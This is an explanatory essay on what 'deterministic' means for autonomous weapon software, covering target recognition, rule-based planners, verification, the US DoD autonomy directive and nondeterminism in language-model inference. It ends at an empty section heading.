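# Deterministic Programming and Learned Components in Autonomous Weapon Systems: What "Deterministic" Can and Cannot Guarantee

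## Where software decides in a weapon system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack a target without a further decision from the person who activated it. Software selects the target. In some of these weapons, engineers wrote every rule the software follows. In others, the software relies partly on a statistical model trained on examples, such as one that recognises vehicles in video. Navies and air-defence units have used rule-based autonomous weapons since the 1980s. Trained models are newer, and much of the current debate about autonomous weapons concerns them.

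Some makers of military autonomy say their systems are deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same internal state always gives the same output. They usually claim that fixed code chooses among courses of action that people approved and tested in simulation before the mission. (A course of action is one complete option open to a force or a machine, with its steps and its conditions for use.) Commanders have good reason to want this, since it is hard to answer for a machine whose next move nobody can foresee. But this claim covers only the planner, the program that selects or assembles the course of action, and the planner works on facts that other parts of the system supply.

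Those other parts may be fixed-rule software, whose decision rules people wrote, or learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, when an older system such as the Army's Patriot or the Navy's Aegis malfunctions, engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output, whereas a trained network's rules emerge from its data and can be opaque even to its designers. An opaque network can still be deterministic, returning the same answer to the same picture every time, so the group confuses opacity with nondeterminism when it adds that neural networks "are not deterministic algorithms".

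### One mission in five steps

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is sent to patrol a stretch of sea, look for one class of military vessel, and either report or attack any it finds. The mission proceeds through sensing, identification, planning, authorisation and action, and both explicitly programmed software and learned components can be used in every step.

Sensing turns light and radio echoes into a list of objects. Written rules can do much of this. A radar processor compares the strength of each echo with a threshold, drops whatever falls below it, and joins echoes from successive sweeps into one track if a real object could have moved that far between sweeps. An engineer chose the threshold and can explain why. Cameras usually rely on a learned component, a neural network trained on many pictures in which people had drawn boxes around the ships. The network learns to draw boxes around the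 ships in new pictures, without any line of code that describes a ship.

The software must then identify each object on the list. Fixed-rule software compares a vessel's length, speed, radar emissions and response to a recognition signal with a table. A trained classifier instead gives each possible label a score, say 0.91 for the military class and 0.06 for a trawler. A written rule then commonly treats the vessel as military if the score for that class exceeds 0.9. This rule is fixed, but its result is only as reliable as the classifier's score.

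The planner now has a vessel's class and position, the remaining fuel, the weather and the orders in force. A fixed-rule planner eliminates the approved courses of action whose conditions these facts do not meet, ranks the rest by a formula and returns the highest-ranked one. A learned component might rank the options itself or propose a new one. Scale AI, an American AI company, uses "agentic warfare" to describe systems that would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions and offer commanders courses of action, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

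Authorisation is the permission to use force. A person may give it for each target by pressing a button, or hours ahead by setting limits on area, time and type of target, which software then checks. Fixed rules suit such checks well, because a position is either inside the permitted area or outside it. Learned components come in where people and the machine exchange information. If the operator speaks an order, a trained model has to turn the words into settings. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms early in 2026. An operator who approves a target on a screen may also be relying on a learned component, because the target's label may have come from a classifier.

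An autopilot then steers the aircraft, using a formula to correct the difference between where it is and where it should be. A trained vision model can help when jamming cuts the radio link. Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the quadcopters could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal and could use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets.

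### Verification and validation

Software can carry out a bad rule perfectly. Engineers therefore check separately that the software meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do (verification), and that the specification fits how the software will actually be used (validation).

Suppose a small delivery drone is specified to turn for home when its battery falls to 20 per cent. In repeated tests it turns at 20 per cent every time, so the software passes verification. Then a customer sends it five kilometres downwind. It turns at 20 per cent, meets the wind head-on and comes down halfway back. Because the program is deterministic, it will do the same whenever those conditions recur. The fault is in the specification, which was written with calm air in mind, so checking the code against it could not have revealed the problem. Simulations need validation too, because even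 a million simulated flights would have confirmed the rule if the simulated air was also still.

Learned components are also hard to verify because testers need a specification to verify against, and nobody knows how to define the difference between a patrol boat and a trawler in terms of pixels. That is why engineers trained a network to tell them apart. Testers can measure the network's error rate on labeled images, but that rate is good evidence of how it will perform at sea only to the extent that the test images resemble those its sensors will capture there.

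AI tools now write some of the code in fixed-rule software. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 classes AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Code that passes such a review and then stays unchanged still consists of explicit rules that an engineer can read. For most purposes it belongs with fixed-rule software, which means that category now includes some rules that people reviewed but did not write.

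### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 edition said "human operator". The 2023 edition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, so the change has little effect. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if the operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

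These definitions do not depend on how the software works, so a weapon described as deterministic may or may not be autonomous. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, runs on written rules and is an autonomous weapon when its crew puts it in automatic mode. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, completes its attack without help, but only after a human has selected the target, according to Transformer. This makes it semi-autonomous under the US definition.

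The category can also change while the code stays the same. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and run a whole mission, yet by its chief executive's account in 2023 an operator must still approve each attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. The same article has a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. May it hunt them one by one? The directive does not settle when a specific group stops being one. A deterministic planner would treat the case identically every time, following whatever its programmers had assumed, and whether they assumed the right thing is a matter for validation. (The directive demands rigorous verification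 and validation, incidentally, without defining either term.)

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive's 2023 text within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to express concern about a rapid rewrite and asked what would offset the risks if the new version compressed testing, verification and validation.

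### Weapons and the software that recommends targets

Much military AI is not part of any weapon. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, of October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, divide military operations into three stages. Leaders decide to start an operation, commanders and their staffs work out what to strike during it, and forces then use particular weapons against those targets. AI decision-support systems, which find and recommend possible targets, belong to the second stage, the targeting process, and Horowitz and Kahn insist that these are not weapon systems. Humans decide whether to go ahead and pass the targets to operators, whose weapons may be autonomous to varying degrees.

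The best-known decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven makes this work much faster. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Americans for Responsible Innovation observes that it is less clear whether those humans have the time and capacity to assess the software's recommendations.

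CSIS disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn and would treat the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's text supports the narrower reading for deciding which rules apply, because it expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. That reading is less useful for judging a promise of determinism. If decision-support software proposes the wrong building, an officer approves it, and a missile with entirely hand-written guidance code flies to the coordinates, the missile has worked as its makers promised. The mistake occurred before launch, in software that the directive does not cover.

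### Old automatic weapons and new mixed ones

Weapons that engage targets automatically have been in service for decades. The Pentagon fielded Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system, and the Navy's Phalanx close-in guns in the 1980s, and Horowitz and Kahn note that both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Horowitz, whose Pentagon job included overseeing the office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s, often with "essentially deterministic" software. A Phalanx operator who sees more missiles coming than the crew can handle switches on the algorithm, and the gun then finds and hits them by itself.

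These weapons drew little protest, and E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) gives two reasons: their programming works within strict parameters that the systems cannot change, and shooting at ordnance raises few legal or ethical difficulties. The setting is probably a third reason, since few things over open water move like an anti-ship missile and a short list of written conditions is usually enough to identify one. Such conditions can still fail, as Patriot's fatal accidents showed.

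Trained models let a machine look for hidden ground vehicles and people, whereas older systems tracked missiles and jets in empty air. This wider range of targets is a large part of their appeal, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The resulting systems usually combine learned and conventional software. Drones like those flown in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on a cheap computer, which judges in a split second whether something is a target, while everything else runs on remote servers, according to Transformer. Large language models have so far been used mainly away from the weapon itself. Press reports say Anthropic's Claude is part of Maven, but Horowitz and Kahn doubt that such models yet add anything useful to an autonomous weapon, and they expect that adding one would greatly increase the testing the weapon needs.

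In most of the systems described so far, a person still picks the target, but reports from the war in Ukraine describe attacks in which nobody did. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts a 2024 strike by ten drones on a field near Bakhmut that killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets. In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026), relaying the *New York Times*, says that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the area and that its onboard AI reportedly chose the object to hit. Both accounts need some caution, because the first rests on a manufacturer's word and the second on Ukrainian investigators and experts who worked from wreckage. If the Zaporizhzhia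 account is right, the drone followed written instructions to the area, where a trained model chose the target.

Suppose the patrol aircraft has a planner of the kind that makers advertise, whose written code chooses among approved options and always makes the same choice from the same facts. A trained network supplies those facts. Another may turn the operator's spoken words into orders, and staff officers may have picked the patrol area on the advice of a decision-support system. A maker who calls the planner deterministic is promising only that the same facts will lead to the same choice, and that promise doesn't cover how the facts, the orders or the patrol area were produced.

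## What "deterministic" means

A program is deterministic if its input and its current state together fix both its output and its next state. In symbols:

(s′, y) = f(s, x)

Here x is the input, s is the state (everything the program has stored so far), y is the output and s′ is the state after the step. The function f is a rule that gives exactly one result for each combination of s and x. A program is nondeterministic if at least one combination of state and input allows more than one result. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) gives the example of an arbiter, a component that shares out a resource. When two requests arrive at the same moment, it may grant either first.

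Deterministic software can respond differently to identical inputs if its state has changed, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the patrol aircraft reports a vessel at the first sighting and stays silent at the second. The two pictures may be identical, but the aircraft added the vessel to its list of reported vessels after the first sighting.

### What counts as an input

The definition does not specify what belongs in the input x. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), the Berkeley computer scientist Edward Lee considers a program that receives data while it runs. He argues that it makes no sense to ask whether the program is deterministic until someone decides whether the data's arrival time is part of the input.

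Edwards's *On Determinism* calls a system deterministic if the outputs in its designer's model depend only on the program and the inputs in that model. Factors the model leaves out, such as the compiler's choices, the speed of the chip and fluctuations in its supply voltage, may change how long the program takes or how much power it uses, but not those outputs. By this test, a program that can read the clock is deterministic only if the model's inputs include the current time and fine details of how fast the program runs.

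Adding inputs can therefore make almost any claim of determinism true. A program whose answer depends on which of two messages arrives first is deterministic if the exact arrival times count as input. But that claim is not much use, because no tester can try every possible timing and no commander can control it. A useful claim lists inputs that people can set in a test and record in the field. For the patrol aircraft's planner, the list would include the facts it receives but not the ship itself, and two sightings of the same ship can give the planner different facts.

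Lee also argues that determinism is a property of models, not of physical things. A program's text is a model, and the chip is meant to behave as it specifies. Chips do this very reliably, repeating the same logical operation billions of times a second for years, but overheating can cause errors and a stray particle can flip a bit in memory. Machines that join software to physical processes are modeled with differential equations, digital logic and ordinary programs. Each of these models is deterministic, but Lee observes that combining them does not preserve determinism. One reason is that a program's text usually doesn't specify how long each step takes. An aircraft keeps moving during the computation, so the same steering correction computed slightly later produces a different flight path.

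### Six properties that determinism does not include

A result is *repeatable in practice* if a tester can run the test again and get the same result. Determinism guarantees this only if the tester can restore the program's state and inputs, and a tester at sea cannot recreate the previous day's waves and light. Engineers therefore record the sensor data and replay it through the software. A nondeterministic program may also give the same result a thousand times in a row, because the rare order of events that would change the result has not yet occurred.

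Deterministic behaviour is not always *predictable by a person*. A chess program may always answer a given position with the same move, but a person would have to play as well as the program to foresee all its moves. Some random behaviour, however, is predictable enough. If a planner picks at random between two safe routes around an island, the crew still knows which harbour the boat will reach.

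For software to be *specified in advance*, people must have written down beforehand what it should do. A function can exist without anyone having written it down, as in a trained network.

A system is *explainable* if somebody can say why a given input led to a given output. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats this as separate from predictability: a system should do what people expect, and do it for reasons they can understand. Explainability is also separate from specification, because a training program can produce a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read even though nobody wrote them.

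Determinism makes a system easier to verify. Lee points out that a deterministic model defines a single correct behaviour for given inputs, so a tester can compare the machine against it, whereas a nondeterministic model may allow many. But each test covers only one input. A planner that takes ten facts, each with a hundred possible values, has 10²⁰ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Determinism is also not necessary for verification. Lee notes that a small nondeterministic model can represent a whole family of behaviours, and that engineers can sometimes prove a safety property of such a model when the equivalent deterministic one has too many states to check.

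The delivery drone that turned for home at 20 per cent battery and came down halfway had every other property on this list, but its behaviour was not *right for the situation*. Camacho (2026), in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, uses the engineers' term "functional insufficiency" for unsafe behaviour in which no component has failed. Camacho, who works for the software-testing company Parasoft, raises this as a problem of AI, but the drone had the same problem without using AI.

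### Hard cases

Engineers call a trained image classifier frozen when its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, no longer change. The classifier multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the products, and repeats this through many layers until it has a score for each label. None of these steps involves chance. If the arithmetic always runs in the same order, the same image file yields the same scores, so the network meets the definition of deterministic, even though nobody wrote its rules and often nobody can explain them.

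*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) summarises research finding that small differences in how computers carry out the training calculations can, on their own, make results vary about as much as changing the random seed does. Retraining on the same data may therefore produce a different function, so a maker can't assume that the old network's test results hold for the new one.

Software can fail the definition even when people wrote every rule. Suppose one process in the patrol aircraft updates a vessel's position, first the latitude and then the longitude, while another reads the position to check whether the vessel is inside the permitted area. If the second process reads the position between the two updates, it combines the new latitude with the old longitude and checks a point where the vessel may never have been. Programmers call this a race. The result depends on the timing of the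 two processes, which may vary with how busy the processor is, and testers can run the program a million times without triggering the error. Lee blames many of the flaws in large programs on mechanisms of this kind, above all threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side and share memory.

Some designs prevent races. Edwards describes one from the computer scientist Gilles Kahn, in which processes share no memory and pass data only through queues. A process that needs an item must wait for it and cannot check whether the queue is empty. No process can therefore act on the order in which the others ran, so every schedule produces the same sequence of data in each queue. Aircraft control software often uses a related approach, in which the parts advance together in fixed steps.

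Even a single-threaded program can have more than one meaning. The C standard does not specify the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. In Edwards's example, the call `foo(a=1, a=2)` may leave `a` equal to 1 or 2, depending on the compiler. Each compiled version may behave the same way every time, so testing one would not reveal the ambiguity. His compiler could warn about this line, but it missed the same fault when he moved the two assignments into separate functions. A claim of determinism should therefore refer to the compiled program installed in the machine, because the source code alone may not determine its behavior.

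A random search can be deterministic. Suppose a planner generates 10,000 random routes and keeps the best. The random numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, the planner generates the same 10,000 routes and chooses the same one each time. Nobody could predict which one without running the search, and a different seed might lead to a different choice. Even with a fixed seed, the result may change if the search stops after two seconds instead of after 10,000 routes, because a busy processor will try fewer routes in that time.

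A system that keeps learning in use also satisfies the definition, provided its weights count as part of the state. But because those weights change, it may label the same picture a trawler on Monday and a patrol boat on Friday, and Monday's tests are weak evidence of how Friday's version will behave. The US aviation regulator distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the regulator's warning that learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken "their original safety profile". To limit this, Camacho describes using one copy of the model to fly the mission while another learns, and replacing the first with the second only after the second has passed defined checks.

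Finally, a deterministic process can be so sensitive to its starting value that its determinism hardly helps anyone predict it. For example, suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole part of the result, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. Each step also doubles any small error in the starting value, so an error of one millionth grows to about half the range in nineteen steps. Someone who knows the rule but can measure the starting value to only six decimal places cannot predict where the sequence will be by then.

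Physical contact can produce an even sharper break. Lee imagines a ball at rest between two others that approach it from opposite sides. If one collision comes first, Newton's laws give a single outcome. If the masses differ, that outcome depends on which ball arrives first, however small the gap between the collisions. If the collisions are simultaneous, more than one outcome satisfies the laws. Written decision rules contain similar breaks. When a planner ranks its options by a formula and two of them have nearly equal scores, a gust of wind that shifts the position estimate by a metre can change its choice.

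### Language models with random sampling switched off

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. In a four-token example in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), that token's probability is 64 per cent at temperature 1 and 87 per cent at 0.5. At temperature zero, the decoder normally takes the token with the highest score, but the same prompt often still produces different answers.

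The cause starts with rounding. Binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimal cannot represent one third, so a computer stores the nearest number it can and rounds again after each addition. The order of addition can therefore change the last digit. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model adds up enormous numbers of products for every token, so the order can matter in many places.

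In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, found that the order changes between runs of a language model mainly because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A common explanation had been that the many cores of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable moments and the chip adds their results as they come in. He and his colleagues argued that this is mostly wrong for language models. Willison (2025) quotes their observation that the calculation behind a token usually contains "not a single atomic add", the operation that would add results in order of arrival.

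*LLM-42* (2026) describes how the arithmetic routines, or kernels, adapt to the batch. Depending on the size of its input, a kernel may calculate a long sum in one go or split it into parts that the chip handles in parallel. This changes the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the result. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get slightly different scores because other people's prompts arrived alongside it the second time. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, the difference can reverse their ranking, and the model continues from a different word. Hydari and Iqbal show why this matters more when software acts on the output. In their example of a customer-service system, a few different tokens turn an instruction to look up an order into one to escalate the case.

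Such reversals are rare at any one token, but a single early one can change the rest of a long answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that differences in thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's service were sparse and clustered at a few positions. According to a forum summary of the Thinking Machines post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 distinct answers. The company then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This strongly supports the company's explanation, at least for the model and server it tested.

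LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, has built on these kernels. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cautions that making output identical sacrifices speed, since kernels that vary their method do so to run faster. It also lists other sources of variation, including kernels that add results in the order they arrive. Moving a model to other hardware can also change its answers, even if the batch stays the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites experiments in which the type and number of processors, and the precision of the stored numbers, changed both the outputs and the accuracy of reasoning models.

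Whether a language model at temperature zero is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. If the server's kernels behave the same way each time, the whole batch of prompts determines the output. Each user supplies only one prompt in the batch, so the same prompt can produce different outputs when the other prompts change. This matters if a manufacturer uses a language model on a shared server to turn spoken orders into settings. A small vision model on a drone avoids this problem if it processes one frame at a time, because no other users' requests are in the batch.

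### "Neural networks are not deterministic"

Americans for Responsible Innovation made this claim in April 2026, and Camacho made a version of it in May. He writes that classical software gives the same outputs for the same inputs and that deep-learning models do not, because training data, confidence thresholds and "subtle variations in sensor inputs" influence their results. None of these makes a frozen network nondeterministic. The training data shaped the network before it went into service, and a confidence threshold is a fixed number. A picture with slightly different light is a different input, and the definition allows different inputs to give different outputs. A radar processor with a programmed threshold can also change its answer when an echo weakens slightly.

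Official documents disagree about whether AI is deterministic. Slides on AI safety from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), state that "Learned AI creates deterministic algorithms", while the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature" of AI algorithms. The slides are right about a frozen network. The research plan's wording fits some other systems better, such as a language model that samples at random or runs on a shared server. A network that learns in use evolves but can still be deterministic.

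Treating nondeterminism as the main problem with trained networks could lead engineers to make the outputs repeatable without making them correct. They could freeze the weights, fix the seeds and use kernels that always add in the same order. A manufacturer could then demonstrate identical outputs, down to the last digit, over a million runs, even if the network misclassified the same trawler as a warship in every run.

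The critics have a sound point, but Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it better in saying that a network's decision rules are "learned rather than specified". With the radar threshold, an engineer can look up the exact strength at which the answer changes and check whether it is right. A classifier also has a boundary between "trawler" and "patrol boat", but nobody chose where it lies. Testers can write partial requirements, such as a rule that a slight change in brightness should not change the label, and can sometimes prove that a network meets one, but they lack a full specification.

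The EU's aviation safety agency therefore proposed, in a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), to shift much of the checking to the training and test data. This means checking whether the data are correct, whether they represent the conditions of use, and whether the model's performance carries over to data it has not seen. That approach makes sense only if the problem lies in what the network learned, which repeating the same test on the same picture would not address.

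The table compares the hard cases on all six properties. Knowing whether a system is deterministic is not enough to work out its other properties.

| Case | Deterministic? | Repeatable in practice? | Predictable by a person? | Specified in advance? | Explainable? | Open to verification? | Right for the situation only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, arithmetic in fixed order | Yes | Yes, with the same file | Often not | No | Often not | In part | what it learned fits the scene |
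| Written rules with a timing race | No, unless exact timing counts as input | Not reliably | Usually, until the race goes wrong | The rules, but not the order of events | Yes, if a log kept the timing | Yes, but tests can miss the race | the rules fit and events come in a safe order |
| Random search with a fixed seed | Yes | Yes, if it stops after a fixed count | Not without running it | The method, but not the result | In part, from the scores | Yes, against written limits on the result | the scoring formula fits |
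| System that learns in use | Yes, if the weights count as state | Only from a saved copy | Less so as it changes | No | Often not | In part, and only for the version tested | recent learning has not made it worse |
| Written rule with extreme sensitivity | Yes | Only with exactly the same inputs | Only a few steps ahead | Yes | Yes, from exact records | Yes, over ranges of input | measurement errors stay too small to matter |
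| Language model at temperature zero on a shared server | For the whole batch, but not for one prompt | Not reliably | Roughly | No | Often not | In part | the answer fits the request, whichever way near-ties fall |

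## Choosing among courses of action approved in advance

A planner can have most of the properties in that table at once if its makers only let it choose from a limited number of courses of action that people wrote down before the mission.

### The parts of the planner

The planner runs in a loop, perhaps once a second or once a minute. Each time, it reads the current facts and starts with its library, the stored list of approved options. Each option has its own conditions, such as a minimum battery charge, and the planner drops any option whose conditions do not hold. It then predicts where each remaining option would lead and drops any that would end in a forbidden state, such as a position outside the permitted area. Forbidden states apply to every option, so an engineer who adds an option later does not have to write those limits in again.

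A scoring rule gives each surviving option a number, and the planner picks the one with the highest score. If two options tie, a tie-break rule decides between them, usually by a fixed order of preference. Without a written tie-break rule, the choice may depend on something accidental, such as which option the program loaded first. If no option survives, the planner returns a default.

### A reconnaissance drone with four options

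Suppose an unarmed drone is photographing an area. It can continue its survey, hold by circling in place, return to its home field, or ask its operator what to do. Once a minute, the planner reads the visibility, the state of the radio link, whether the home field is open, and the reserve, which is the share of a full battery that would be left after flying home in the present wind. This drone should therefore not come down halfway back, as the delivery drone did.

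| Option | Conditions, all of which must hold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the survey | Reserve at least 15%; visibility at least 2 km | Visibility in km, up to 10 |
| Ask: send a question and circle | Reserve at least 10%; link working; no earlier question waiting | 4 |
| Hold: circle | Reserve at least 10% | 3 |
| Return | Home field open | 1 |

The forbidden states are positions outside both the survey area and the corridor home, and positions within a kilometre of another aircraft. Ties go to whichever option comes first in the order return, ask, hold, continue. The default is to hold. An operator's answer to a question replaces the scores for ten minutes, provided the facts meet the conditions of the chosen option.

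On one afternoon, with no other aircraft about, the planner produces this run:

| Time | Reserve | Visibility | Question waiting? | Surviving options and scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 40% | 8 km | No | Continue 8, ask 4, hold 3, return 1 | Continue |
| 14:10 | 31% | 3 km | No | Ask 4, continue 3, hold 3, return 1 | Ask |
| 14:11 | 30% | 3 km | Yes | Continue 3, hold 3, return 1 | Hold, by the tie-break |
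| 14:32 | 9% | 3 km | Yes | Return 1 | Return |

Mist comes in at 14:10 and the drone sends the operator a question. The operator is busy and doesn't reply. The drone circles for twenty minutes, until its reserve falls below 10 per cent and flying home is the only course of action left. An engineer with the table and the log can explain every step.

Now suppose that at 14:36 a broken-down aircraft blocks the runway and the home field closes. The drone can't return, and its reserve is too low for the other three options, so the planner uses the default and the drone circles until the runway clears or the battery runs out. The people who chose that default were planning for a brief loss of sensor data, when circling is sensible. They required a 10 per cent reserve before the drone could ask for help, because it has to wait in the air for an answer. Each decision was reasonable, but together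 they prevent the drone from asking for help when it has no other option but to circle.

A program that checks every combination of conditions would have found this gap before the flight, since a low reserve with a closed field always leaves the list empty. It would not find a gap caused by a condition that is missing from the table. For example, if a group of soldiers below the drone walked into the open waving a white cloth, a human pilot would call somebody. The table has no column for white cloths, and every fact it does have would be unchanged, so the planner would choose to continue and the log would show nothing unusual.

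### Tables, state machines, trees and search

The drone's rules form a table, which suits a planner with few options because people can read it row by row. Tables become awkward when the right choice depends on what the machine was doing before. The drone already needs an extra fact, "question waiting", to track this.

In a state machine, the drone is always in one state, such as surveying or circling, and for each state the engineer lists the events that move it to another. Four states allow up to 12 such transitions, and 12 states allow up to 132. State machines have long been the standard choice for switching between tasks, according to the textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017). But each transition passes control to the next state without returning it, so an engineer who changes one state has to check all the transitions to and from it.

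*A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) recounts that computer-game programmers met this problem before roboticists did, because their characters needed large repertoires early on, and invented behaviour trees to solve it. The activities sit at the ends of the branches, and the rules for switching between them sit in the nodes above. On every cycle a signal runs down from the top, and each branch it reaches reports that it has succeeded, failed or is still running. A common type of node tries its branches from left to right until one succeeds or is still running. For the drone, the leftmost branch might be "if the reserve is low, return", the next "if visibility is poor, ask", and the last "continue". The order of the branches then replaces the scoring rule and the tie-break. Because the signal starts from the top each time, a reserve that runs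 low interrupts whatever the drone was doing. In the textbook's example, a robot that drops the ball it is placing goes back to picking it up, or to looking for it.

According to *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022), a branch of a behavior tree only has to determine whether it has succeeded. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* points out that the branch's designer does not need to know which activity will come next, so engineers can move branches without rewriting them. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) adds that trees take longer to learn than state machines, since a reader must first understand the control nodes. It also treats the choice between the two as purely a matter of design, because they can produce similar behaviour. A maker's statement that its planner uses one or the other is therefore weak evidence about safety.

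Tables, state machines and trees select an activity that somebody wrote out, whereas a search planner assembles a plan from smaller steps. Starting from the present situation, it uses an internal model to predict the result of each possible first step, then of each possible second step from there, and so on to a set depth. It scores the end points and returns the sequence that leads to the best one. Chess programs work in much this way. The search is deterministic if it tries the steps in a fixed order, breaks ties by a written rule and stops after a fixed amount of work. Engineers can also do the computation in advance and store the answers in a table, as the designers of some aircraft collision-avoidance systems do. Either way, the resulting plan may be one that no person has seen.

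### Linguistic Geometry

Linguistic Geometry is the planning method closest to search. Boris Stilman introduced it in 1992, and his company sells it as software. Stilman, Yakhnis and Umanskiy (2010) describe it as a type of game theory that generates the best strategies for all sides in a conflict. The software represents terrain as a board and vehicles or units as pieces. It calculates possible routes and actions for the pieces on both sides, then chooses a path for each piece. In the standard mode, it repeats the whole calculation after every move, which takes 30 seconds to a minute each time.

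Looking 250 moves ahead in that mode would take two to four hours. The developers added a shortcut that keeps the pieces on their existing tracks until something happens that could change a choice, such as an engagement, the discovery of new enemy forces or a change of mission. The software then recalculates only for the pieces affected, including those working with a piece in the engagement. With this shortcut, a long-term plan takes one to three minutes. Such a plan follows a single course of events, although the outcome of a fight or a decision by the enemy could lead to a different one. Users can compute several plans from slightly different inputs to see how the future might vary. The developers say that experts judged the plans at least as good as those of experienced planners, but that is their own summary of the experiments.

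In Linguistic Geometry, people fix the pieces, the types of mission and the limits in advance, but there is no fixed library of complete plans. A user can specify which kinds of unit a mission may attack, which side they must belong to, and how good the detection must be first. For example, the user can require that a sensor has "identified" a target, not merely detected it. These criteria serve the same purpose as the conditions in the drone's table.

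The best-known argument for making such software deterministic comes from Pete Morrison, chief commercial officer of Bohemia Interactive Simulations. The company, a BAE Systems subsidiary, makes military training software and uses a Linguistic Geometry product through a partnership with Stilman's company. Morrison told Army Technology that the AI "has to be deterministic" and must behave identically on every run unless something in the scenario changes, or the training suffers. If a platoon fights the same simulated battle twice and changes only its route, the instructor wants to attribute any difference in the result to the route. Morrison's more practical reason for avoiding machine learning was that, to his knowledge, nobody has the data needed to train a tactical AI.

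How far the product meets his demand depends on what counts as a variable. In the developers' 2010 account, sensors detect objects and weapons destroy targets with set probabilities. Users can run one scenario many times in a batch and collect statistics on the results, which would be pointless if every run came out the same. So a trainee who repeats a battle exactly may still see a different ending, unless the software also repeats its random draws. The planner could still be deterministic in the useful sense of recommending the same moves whenever the simulated battle reaches the same point.

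### Aegis doctrine statements

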